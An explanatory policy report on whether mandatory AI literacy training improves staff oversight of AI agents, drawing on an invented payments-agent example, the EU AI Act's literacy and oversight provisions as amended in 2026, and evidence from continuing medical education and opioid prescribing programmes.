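# Does mandatory AI literacy training change how staff oversee AI agents?

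## The claim that training improves oversight, step by step

AI literacy training teaches people who work with AI what it can do, where it fails and what harm it can cause. Some employers offer it by choice and others because of a legal duty, such as Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires them to address their staff's AI literacy. Many respond with a short course. Some of the staff who take it supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human input. Part of the case for making the course compulsory is the hope that it will improve their supervision.

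In an invented example, a company's accounts team supervises an agent that makes 1,000 payments a week. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a supplier and an order, and sends the money. Ten of the payments are wrong. One duplicates an earlier payment, another goes to a supplier's old bank account, and a third has an extra digit. The company requires the team to take an AI literacy course. How many of the ten errors does the team now catch that it would otherwise have missed?

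### What overseeing an agent involves

There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic's example is close to the payments case. A user asks the model Claude to file the receipts from a business trip, and Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether to look up the company's expense policy before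 trying again.

Human oversight means checking what an AI agent does and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. The amount of work depends on how the employer sets up the agent. IMDA distinguishes four arrangements. A person may approve every action, only significant steps (such as making a payment), only critical steps (such as a payment above a set amount), or nothing, in which case someone audits the record afterwards. The accounts team would have to give 1,000 approvals a week, a few dozen, or none, depending on the arrangement.

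Overseeing an agent involves more than approving its actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it run, and reviewed what it had produced. An accounts team would do much the same by capping amounts, agreeing how to treat a disputed invoice, watching the payment log and reviewing the week's payments on Friday. The developers rarely watched in real time. They relied on the final review, where they took shortcuts such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Seventeen people, twelve of them from the researchers' own company, cannot represent all overseers. But these were heavy users with good technical knowledge, and they still aimed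 to check efficiently rather than thoroughly.

Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out approval prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. But fewer approvals don't necessarily mean worse supervision. According to *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Digital Watch's summary of the company's usage data, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it proceed without asking more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual.

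The best-known weakness of human overseers is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, takes its definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who separate two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when the clerk overlooks the duplicate invoice. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's bad advice, as when the clerk releases money to the old bank account because the agent's screen shows the supplier as verified. A good track record strengthens the bias. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), defines automation bias as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. The payments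 agent is right 99% of the time, so a clerk who approves everything without looking will also be right 99% of the time.

The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The results show that professional knowledge reduces the bias without removing it, but the percentages do not apply to an accounts office, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was far higher than the payments agent's.

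### Five premises

For a compulsory course to improve oversight, five things have to be true.

1. The rule gets staff to take the course and pay attention to it.
2. They learn something relevant to the agent they supervise.
3. They use it at work.
4. It lasts until a fault appears.
5. What they then do catches the fault, and they are able to act on it.

A rule can get people to attend a course fairly easily, but getting them to pay attention is harder, and compulsion may even make them less attentive. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer*, a 2022 research summary by Sarah Stepanek and Megan Paul, lists voluntary participation among the features associated with more use of training on the job. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect that more motivated people volunteer. The wording of the legal duties shows what employers must do, and anti-harassment training provides a long record of what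 happens when employers make staff take a course about their own conduct.

The training has to fit the job. IMDA wants overseers to know how agents typically fail, for example by getting stuck in a loop after an error or by relying on an outdated policy. It also wants them to know that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Learning to write better chatbot prompts does little to help a clerk deal with a duplicate invoice. Experiments on AI literacy courses test whether people judge AI output better afterwards or only know more about AI.

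Continuing medical education, the courses that qualified doctors take throughout their careers, is the best field for studying whether people apply what they learned at work, because researchers can compare what doctors know with what they do for patients. Security-awareness training, which teaches staff to spot fraudulent emails, is better for studying how long an effect lasts, because an employer can send a harmless fake email weeks or months after the lesson and count how many staff click.

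Someone can feel careful, or spend longer checking, and still release the wrong payment, so experiments on people supervising agents count the faults they find as well as measuring their effort and confidence. Overseers must also let most of the 990 sound payments through, or the company loses the benefit of having an agent. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sterz and others, argue that overseers must want to do the job well, be rewarded for doing it well, and have the competence for it. A course mostly addresses competence. Overseers also need the chance to act. If the agent asks for approval only above €5,000, even a perfectly trained clerk won't see a wrong payment of €900 in time to stop it.

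### How evaluators judge a course

People who evaluate training usually sort the evidence into four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick popularised in the 1950s. The definitions below condense the current wording in Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2018).

| Level | What it covers | In the accounts team |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants find the training favourable, engaging and relevant | Staff rate the course 4.5 out of 5 |
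| Learning | Whether they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment | Staff pass a quiz on how agents fail |
| Behaviour | Whether they apply it back on the job | Staff compare bank details with the supplier file before approving |
| Results | Whether the targeted outcomes occur because of the training and the support around it | Fewer wrong payments leave the bank |

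Most of the dispute about AI literacy courses concerns the gap between the upper two rows and the lower two. Evaluations tend to measure the upper rows. *A systematic review of health sciences students' online learning*, which covers the COVID-19 pandemic, found that 80% of its studies measured reaction, 8% learning and 12% behaviour. None measured results. Those were university courses, so the exact shares mean little for workplaces, but the incentive behind them probably exists there too. Baldwin, Ford and Blume, in *The State of Transfer of Training Research*, point out that a trainer whose employer rewards well-liked sessions has little reason to find out whether anyone uses the content.

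The table suggests an unproven causal chain, in which enjoying a course leads to learning, learning to new behaviour, and behaviour to results. *Analysing synthesis of evidence in a systematic review in health professions education* lists this among the standard criticisms of the model, along with its neglect of other influences on the outcome. In *Sharpening the lens to evaluate interprofessional education and interprofessional collaboration*, Neubauer, Wagner and colleagues (2024) imagine a healthcare team whose members have all learned to work across professions, in a hospital that does not support the necessary work processes. Collaboration fails despite the successful training because it needs both the skills and the organisation. Similarly, a trained accounts team can still fail at oversight if it has no way to recall a payment.

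Researchers call the use at work of what people learned in training "transfer". The usual definition, which QIC-WD quotes from a 1988 review by Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford, is the degree to which trainees effectively apply what they gained in training to the job. Transfer includes generalisation and maintenance. Generalisation means applying a lesson to situations unlike those in the course, as when a clerk who practised on duplicate invoices notices a forged one. Maintenance means that the skill persists over time. Researchers also distinguish what trainees can do when they are prompted and know they are being assessed from what they will do in an ordinary week. A test at the end of a course measures the former, but staff need to catch wrong payments during ordinary work.

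What people learn in training often carries over poorly to their work. Grossman and Salas (2011) cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which the effects of training were substantially smaller on behaviour at work than on tests of learning. They also repeat the much-quoted figure that only 10% of training spending transfers to the job, but this is an estimate from 1982, not a measurement. Methods that look good in the classroom can also do worse outside it. Baldwin and colleagues describe a college baseball team in which players who practised one type of pitch at a time hit better in practice, while those who faced the types in mixed order hit better in real games.

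### Comparing groups and reading effects

Suppose the accounts team caught six of the ten wrong payments in a typical week before the course and catches seven afterwards. The course may have caused the improvement, but so could an update to the agent that made its errors easier to see, an upcoming audit, or a costly mistake that month that frightened everyone. Comparing staff who chose the course with staff who did not is no better, since careful people may be more likely to sign up.

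A randomised control group deals with both problems. The company randomly assigns half the staff to take the course now and the other half to take it in six months. The update, the auditor and the fright affect both halves alike, and careful people are about as likely to be in one as in the other. If the halves are large enough for chance differences to even out, any clear difference in faults caught comes from the course. The comparison has to include everyone in the first half, even those who played the videos without watching them, because the employer is paying for the effect of requiring the course.

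How big an effect sounds depends on whether you report it in absolute or relative terms. An absolute effect is the difference between two rates, in percentage points. A relative effect is that difference as a share of the starting rate. If a team goes from catching six faults in ten to catching seven, the absolute gain is 10 points. In relative terms, the same change means the team catches a sixth more faults and misses a quarter fewer. The two measures differ more when the starting rate is low. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% is a gain of one point, but it doubles the rate.

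### How weak links multiply

Each of the five premises depends on the one before it, so training can still have very little effect overall even if each premise holds fairly well. The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 staff, 95 complete the course. Half of them pay attention, which leaves 47.5. Of those, 80% learn the material, which leaves 38, and half of those still remember it when a fault appears, which leaves 19. These 19 people become 10 percentage points more likely to catch a faulty payment, a figure that accounts for both whether they use the lesson at work and whether they succeed with it.

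0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 points = 1.9 points

If the team initially caught 60% of the wrong payments, it now catches 61.9% on average. With ten wrong payments a week, that is about one more caught every five weeks, or ten a year. Whether this is worth the cost of the course depends on the size of the payments.

In this formula, raising completion from 95% to 100% would increase the gain only from 1.9 points to 2.0, while getting everyone who completes the course to pay attention would double it from 1.9 to 3.8. Completion is the easiest of these figures for an employer to document, but in this example improving it would add the least. If the lesson doesn't improve fault detection, the gain is zero regardless of the other figures.

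The calculation treats the steps as independent, assuming that reaching one doesn't change a person's chances of reaching the next or how much they stand to gain. This could make the estimate too low or too high. If one study finds that half of staff pay attention and another finds that half retain a lesson, multiplying gives a quarter, but the true share is a half if the same conscientious people do both. Those people may also have been catching nearly every fault already, in which case the course adds less than 10 points for them. The calculation also leaves out side effects: a trained clerk might pass a useful habit on to a colleague, or might become overconfident and check less.

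## What the law requires of employers and overseers

Article 4 of the AI Act requires organisations to take measures on their staff's AI literacy but lets them choose which, so it does not make a course compulsory. In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, the European Commission writes that it does not intend to impose mandatory training, but that asking staff to read a system's instructions will often not be enough. When staff have to take a course, their employer has usually made it compulsory.

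An employer may have to make an effort to improve staff's AI literacy, bring staff up to a certain level of it, or put competent people in charge of oversight. People often confuse these three duties. A company that offers its clerks a good course has made an effort, but if half of them learn nothing, it has not brought them up to the required level. If it assigns a well-trained clerk to oversee its payments agent but gives the clerk no power to block a payment, nobody is really overseeing the agent.

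| Duty | Legal basis | Whose skills it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an effort | Article 4, new wording | Everyone who operates or uses AI for the organisation | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Reach a level | Article 4, old wording | The same people | Applied from 2 February 2025 until the new wording replaced it |
| Assign competent overseers | Article 26(2) | Overseers of high-risk AI systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

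### What the Act means by AI literacy

Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The definition does not include checking an AI system's work or stopping it when it goes wrong, so a course could meet it without teaching a clerk to notice that a supplier's bank details have changed. The European Commission nevertheless describes Article 4 as reinforcing the Act's rules on human oversight, which gives official support to the hope that literacy will improve supervision.

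The duty falls on providers, which develop AI systems and supply them or put them to use under their own name, and on deployers, which use AI systems in their work. The accounts company is a deployer, and would also be a provider if it had built the payments agent itself. The duty applies regardless of size or sector, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's federal network regulator, and it extends to contractors who use AI on the company's behalf. It applies even to a firm whose staff only use a chatbot to write advertisements. The Commission advises such a firm to tell its staff about specific risks such as hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true.

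### From a sufficient level to supporting measures

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations to act "to their best extent" to give their staff "a sufficient level of AI literacy". An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (EU) 2026/1744, softened this to a duty to take "measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new version, organisations also do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows both versions.

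The old duty was not absolute, because "to their best extent" excused an employer who tried hard and fell short. But it did let an inspector ask whether clerks knew enough about the agent they supervised. Under the new wording, the inspector can ask only what the employer did and whether it suited the people and the situation. Employers must still take account of what their staff already know, the context in which they use AI, and the people on whom they use it. A general course on chatbot prompts therefore still seems a poor choice for a team that supervises a payments agent. An employer who chose a suitable course seems to meet the duty even if the staff learned nothing from it.

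The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further by moving the duty from employers to the Commission and the member states, which would only have had to "encourage" organisations to ensure AI literacy, according to Inside Privacy's *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion on the digital omnibus*. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) recommended keeping the duty on the organisations that develop and use AI. They wrote that any new duty on the Commission or member states should complement that responsibility, not replace it.

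Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The text they agreed keeps the duty on employers. It also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The data protection authorities had wanted the duty to stay with employers, and it did. They had also wanted employers to go on *ensuring* literacy, but the agreed text requires less than that.

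The European Parliament and Council explain the change in recital 8, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stakeholders had told them that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. They also thought AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a paper from the think tank interface, likewise treats the change as a concession to smaller firms.

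These reasons concern the duty's cost and fit. Recital 8 contains no evidence on whether training had made anyone better at using or overseeing AI. The last reason is also rather optimistic, because firms that don't already treat literacy as a priority are the most likely to do less once the duty softens. Firms that do treat it as a priority lose little by having a legal duty to do so.

### What overseers of high-risk systems need

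The Act's rules on overseers are much closer to what an accounts team would need, but they cover only high-risk AI systems, a category for uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 14 binds the providers of these systems. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, and supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things:

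- understand what it can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The law requires only that overseers be in a position to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Being aware of the bias does not guarantee that they will resist it. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment presumably knew that software makes mistakes, but its wrong suggestions still misled them.

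Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Training is only one of these four requirements. A clerk who has passed every available course still lacks authority if they need a manager's signature to stop a payment, and arguably lacks support if they have to approve 1,000 payments a week on top of other work. The list omits motivation, although Mitchell and colleagues count wanting to do the job well among the conditions for good oversight. The Act does not define "necessary", and it lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified.

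Overseers of high-risk systems should also get more specific material than a general course can offer. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to cover the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for overseeing it. Under Article 9, providers should also train deployers where appropriate. A clerk with these instructions would know roughly how often the payments agent makes mistakes and on which kinds of invoice, which is more useful than knowing that AI systems in general make mistakes.

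For AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as a face, the Act prescribes a procedure as well as the qualities overseers must have. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the double check disproportionate. The requirement reduces reliance on one well-trained person staying alert, but two people who both trust the system can still make the same mistake.

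These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but Parliament and the Council postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. A provider that has lawfully put a given type and model of system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying it without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

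The EDPB and EDPS had expressed concern about the delay and asked the legislators to keep it as short as possible. As things stand, the AI Act will not require any employer to give an overseer competence, authority or support until December 2027. For at least another year, the duty to support literacy will remain the only one of the three in force.

### Is the payments agent high-risk?

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The payments agent is neither. Under the amended Article 6, a system that serves only purposes such as automation or service efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

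Article 6(2) classes the uses listed in Annex III of the Act as high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, include scoring exams, sorting CVs, managing workers and scoring people's credit. Paying suppliers' invoices does not resemble any of these, so the agent is almost certainly not high-risk. Article 26(2)'s requirement to choose competent overseers will therefore not apply to the company's use of it, even after 2027. Only Article 4 covers the agent's supervisors.

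The high-risk category depends on dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company's own financial loss doesn't count as one, so even a system that could send a million euros to a fraudster can fall outside the category. Many of the agents that office workers supervise, including most that write code or process paperwork, will probably fall outside it for the same reason.

Small changes in what the agent does could bring it under these requirements. If the company also let it decide which individual customers may pay in instalments, that would be close to credit scoring. If the agent measured how quickly each clerk overseeing it approved payments and fed the results into their appraisals, the company would be using AI to manage workers and would need competent people to oversee that monitoring.

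A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format without evaluating them might qualify. The provider must document why it thinks the exemption applies. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability.

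### Who enforces Article 4

In each member state, the market surveillance authorities that enforce product rules also enforce the literacy duty. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, as well as deployers in the same corporate group as the provider. Parliament and the Council left other deployers under national supervision, so an ordinary company that buys a payments agent from a software firm will answer to its national authority.

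The softer wording took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. National supervision started on 2 August. Employers had therefore been under a duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy for almost 18 months, but that duty ended six days before the authorities could start enforcing it.

The headline of a press article, *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* (Muñoz-Gallego, 2026), refers to a €15 million fine under Article 4 for failing to train staff in AI and describes it as tottering after the amendment. It is doubtful that this fine ever existed, because the fines in Article 99(3) to (5) of the Act do not cover literacy, according to Cabral's (2025) legal commentary on the original text. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, instead gives €15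 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more, as the maximum fine for breaking transparency rules such as the duty to label deepfakes.

Member states can still set their own penalties, and the European Commission expected national authorities to punish breaches of Article 4 under national law, in proportion to how serious and deliberate they were. The Commission considered a sanction more likely if there was proof that poor training or guidance had led to an incident. Cabral notes that authorities also have non-financial powers.

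Someone who suffers harm may also be able to sue under national law, although the AI Act creates no right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. If the payments agent sent a customer's refund to a stranger, the customer's lawyer might well ask what the clerk who approved it knew about the agent. A lawsuit is probably a more realistic worry for most employers than an inspection, particularly as the Bundesnetzagentur does not require regular checks of literacy measures in advance.

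No authority appears to have penalised anyone under Article 4 so far. Heaton reports that the Commission took its first formal step after enforcement began in late August 2026, when it sent providers of general-purpose models questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The questions did not cover literacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement of the Act as a whole. Four months is a short time for a new supervisory system, so we can infer little from the absence of cases about how strict the authorities will eventually be.

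### Records and certificates

Employers do not need a certificate. The European Commission wrote in 2025 that an internal record of training or other guidance is enough, and that employers have no duty to measure what their staff know. The amendment did not add such a duty. In July 2026 Muñoz-Gallego reported from Brussels that no course or certificate guarantees compliance by itself. The Commission has collected more than 40 examples of literacy initiatives, but it warns that an employer who copies one gains no presumption of compliance.

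Even Provimedia, which sells training, says on its page *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* that the law does not require a certificate, and it quotes the Commission's statement. The page also gives a sensible example of proportionate training, in which a tax office that drafts text with ChatGPT needs less depth than a company running its own high-risk system.

The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording what each measure was, what it covered, how long it took and who attended. For the accounts team, a course outline, a note that it lasted 90 minutes and a list of twelve names would meet most of this recommendation. The regulator also recommends checking regularly whether measures have achieved their objectives, and updating them when systems change. But an employer could file attendance lists every year without finding out whether the team catches more wrong payments. Scholars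 call a programme symbolic compliance if it demonstrates good faith to courts and regulators whether or not it changes what people do.

The same guidance contains a better model for the accounts team. It suggests teaching the basics of data and AI first, then the technology and risks of the particular systems in use, and finally training staff for particular roles. Duplicate invoices and altered bank details would come up only towards the end. An employer who buys only a short introductory course has covered the part least relevant to overseeing an agent, but may still have complied with Article 4 if the staff concerned do only simple work with AI.

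### Courses that the state approves

Texas House Bill 3512, passed in 2025, requires annual AI training for state and local government employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. It builds on an older requirement for yearly cybersecurity training. Only programmes certified by the state's Department of Information Resources count, and local governments must verify that their staff have completed one and report this to the department.

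A public employer in Texas therefore knows exactly which courses will satisfy the law, and an auditor can check compliance by comparing a staff list with completion records. Even so, a clerk in a Texas city's accounts office could complete a certified programme every year and know nothing about how the city's own payment system fails. Employers under Article 4 can't be certain which training will satisfy the law, but they have more freedom to fit it to the job and are expected to do so.

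Britain relies on voluntary training. The government backs free online courses in basic AI skills and offers a digital badge to people who complete them, but employers do not have to ask for it. Like Texas's certification, the badge is a form of accreditation, which means that an outside body approves a course or its provider, usually without testing whether people work differently afterwards.

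## What continuing medical education changes in practice

Medicine has decades of experience with compulsory, accredited courses. In the 1970s, most developed countries began requiring continuing education for doctors, on the theory that up-to-date doctors would treat patients better. Researchers can track the effects in doctors' prescriptions, tests and referrals.

### Credits, licences and accreditation

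American doctors need a set number of credits, which count hours of approved education, to renew their licences and to keep their privileges, meaning their permission to treat patients at a particular hospital. Texas requires 24 hours of formal courses every two years, including two on topics such as pain treatment, according to the Texas Medical Association. States add topics when a problem worries the public. *Suicide Literacy* (2025), which argues for national training in suicide prevention, counts 47 states that require education on opioid prescribing but only three that require training in assessing suicide risk.

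Accreditors approve the organisations that run the courses, and in the 1990s they asked for little evidence of results. According to *Does CME Work?* (1998), accreditation principles then required providers to document only that doctors perceived some change or learning.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made similar checks more recently, when it audited courses on long-acting opioids. For a *JAMA Internal Medicine* review of the programme behind these courses, Heyward, Olson and colleagues (2019) obtained 9,739 pages of the agency's documents. Each year the FDA audited at least a tenth of the courses that the drugs' manufacturers had funded. It compared their content with its own outline and checked whether they disclosed the funding, as the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) requires. Between 69% and 90% of the audited courses passed, depending on the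 year. The others all failed because a provider had not disclosed its funding or had not resolved a conflict of interest. These checks are worth making, since drug companies profit from what doctors prescribe, but a course could pass all of them without changing what doctors prescribe.

Some doctors also have to study topics they have no use for. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) objects that quite a few states make pathologists take opioid courses even if they never prescribe anything.

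### Trials of courses against no course

The best evidence on whether medical courses work is Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), in which Forsetlund, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed 215 trials with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors. They mainly compared clinicians who got a course, alone or as the main part of a larger programme, with clinicians who got nothing.

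The reviewers measured how often clinicians followed a recommended practice and adjusted for differences that existed before the course. In a hypothetical example, two groups of doctors both order a recommended test for 50% of the patients who need it. After one group takes a course, the trained doctors order it for 58% and the untrained doctors for 54%. The course's effect is 4 percentage points, which is the trained doctors' 8-point improvement minus the untrained doctors' 4-point improvement.

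| Yes-or-no outcome | Comparisons | Median change | Middle half of results | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians follow the recommended practice | 65 | 4.00 points | 0.29 to 13.00 points | 6.79 points |
| Patients have the desired health outcome | 15 | 0.10 points | 0.00 to 4.00 points | 3.30 points |

About a quarter of the comparisons showed almost no change in practice, while another quarter showed a gain of 13 percentage points or more. If an AI literacy course did as well as the median medical course, an accounts team that now catches 60% of wrong payments would catch 64%. With ten wrong payments a week, the team would catch one more every two and a half weeks.

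Patients' health improved much less than practice did. Other trials, which measured outcomes on a scale, such as blood pressure, showed the same pattern, with a median relative improvement of 20% in practice and 2% in patients' health. This may be because patients don't always take the drugs that doctors now correctly prescribe, or because the benefit is too small or too slow for a trial to detect.

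Cochrane rates the certainty of these results as moderate. The reviewers left trials with a high risk of bias out of the main analysis, which was sensible because such trials tended to report larger effects. They wrote that more trials comparing courses with no course are unlikely to change the answer, so they will stop updating that comparison. The previous version of the review, which *Improving knowledge and changing behavior towards guideline based decisions in diabetes care* summarises, found 81 trials and a median gain in practice of 6 points, so the estimate has shrunk a little as evidence has accumulated.

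Doctors learn more from courses than they apply in practice. *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, a review of training for health workers, cites Mansouri and Lockyer's 2007 meta-analysis of 31 studies. Courses had a medium effect on doctors' knowledge but only a small effect on their performance and on patient outcomes.

### Lectures, workshops and other features

For years the standard advice was to replace lectures with interactive sessions. Much of that advice goes back to *Impact of formal continuing medical education* (Davis and colleagues, 1999), which found 14 randomised trials of 17 courses. Nine of the courses improved practice. Seven trials reported enough data to calculate an effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much doctors normally differ from one another. Across all formats the effect was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.97,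 so it could have been zero. For interactive and mixed sessions it was 0.67, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.45, which only just excludes zero. Davis and colleagues concluded that lectures alone do not appear to work, but said that this rested on a small number of trials.

Cervero and Gaines (2015), in *The Impact of CME on Physician Performance and Patient Health Outcomes*, reached a similar conclusion from eight systematic reviews published since 2003. Courses worked better if they were interactive, longer and repeated, used several methods, and dealt with outcomes that doctors considered important. Courses improved doctors' performance more reliably than patients' health. ACCME commissioned and funded the report version, *Effectiveness of Continuing Medical Education*. As an accreditor, it has an interest in evidence that courses work, though Cochrane reached much the same conclusion about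 their average effect. The eight reviews also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because reviews of the same subject often include the same trials.

However, the Cochrane review found that lectures and shorter meetings were associated with larger gains in practice. Only a handful of trials compared interactive and lecture-based courses directly, and the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low, so it remains unclear which format works better.

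Larger gains also went with:

- better attendance;
- clinicians who had seldom followed the recommendation before;
- simple behaviours rather than complex ones;
- outcomes of high importance;
- doing more of something rather than less;
- respected colleagues as teachers;
- setting goals and giving feedback.

These are correlations between trials, and the reviewers tested 22 possible explanations, so some will have turned up by chance. For example, skills training went with smaller gains, more likely because trial designers add it when the task is hard than because it makes people worse at their jobs. The link with simple behaviours is easier to believe, because a doctor can start ordering one extra test the next morning.

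### When doctors cannot refuse the course

Clinicians in most of these trials chose the course or accepted an invitation, whereas a legal requirement also brings in people who would not otherwise have come. The link between attendance and larger gains suggests that requiring attendance could help, but people who come only because they have to may be less attentive. Evidence on compulsory courses is much more limited than evidence on courses in general, and most of it concerns opioids.

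The strictest American example is a programme for fast-acting fentanyl, which patients take as a lozenge, tablet or spray. The FDA has approved these products only for sudden bouts of cancer pain in patients whose bodies are already used to opioids. Any dose could stop the breathing of someone who isn't used to them. From March 2012, doctors and pharmacists had to complete training, patients had to sign an agreement about the risks, and distributors could supply only enrolled pharmacies. The FDA calls this kind of programme a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy.

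Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, compared what prescribers knew with what patients received. Among prescribers surveyed, 87.4% knew after one year that patients without opioid tolerance must not have these drugs, and 91.8% knew after five years. Yet insurance claims in the fourth-year report indicated that 51% of patients on the drugs (12,916 of 25,322) were not opioid-tolerant. A year later, the share was between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

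The figures on knowledge and practice come from different groups, so they don't show that nine in ten doctors knew the rule and half of them broke it. Each survey closed after about 300 paid responses, and only 6% of the prescribers contacted over the years took part. A few careless doctors could also have written a large share of the prescriptions. The surveys contain better evidence of a gap between what prescribers knew and what they did. In the fourth year, 34.2% of prescribers said they prescribed the drugs for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, contrary to the compulsory training. When the next survey asked whether the FDA had approved that use, only 18.4% wrongly thought it had.

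Enforcement was weak. The manufacturers, who ran the programme, could expel doctors who prescribed to the wrong patients, but there is no report that they did. The FDA also changed the form that doctors signed, after manufacturers and some doctors complained that it restricted clinical judgement. Doctors had originally signed the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". On the new form they stated only that they understood what opioid tolerance meant, so they could sign truthfully and still prescribe to a patient who was not tolerant.

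*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) reported a more favourable result. The study used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. The data were prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Before the programme, 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share dropped by 6.4 percentage points when the programme began and kept falling. Total prescriptions fell by 26.7% at first but began to rise again about a year later. The share going to patients without cancer did not clearly change in the main analysis.

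The share of unsuitable patients fell from 30% in one study but was still 51% in the other. The figures differ partly because the studies define tolerance differently. The manufacturers' analysis required a sufficient opioid dose on each of the seven days immediately before the prescription. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days. The patients also had different insurance. The programme may well have improved prescribing while leaving much of it unsafe.

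Even that improvement may not come from the education. The paperwork and the limits on distribution began at the same time, and the number of prescribers fell steeply and stayed down. Doctors may have learned to choose patients better, or those who had prescribed the drugs casually may have stopped prescribing them when they saw the enrolment forms.

### An optional course for comparison

Manufacturers had to offer the courses on long-acting opioids whose audits are described above, but doctors did not have to take them. The FDA wanted 60% of about 320,000 prescribers to complete one between 2012 and 2016, but only 27.6% did. This low uptake is the best argument for making training mandatory, because it suggests that most busy professionals will skip an optional course.

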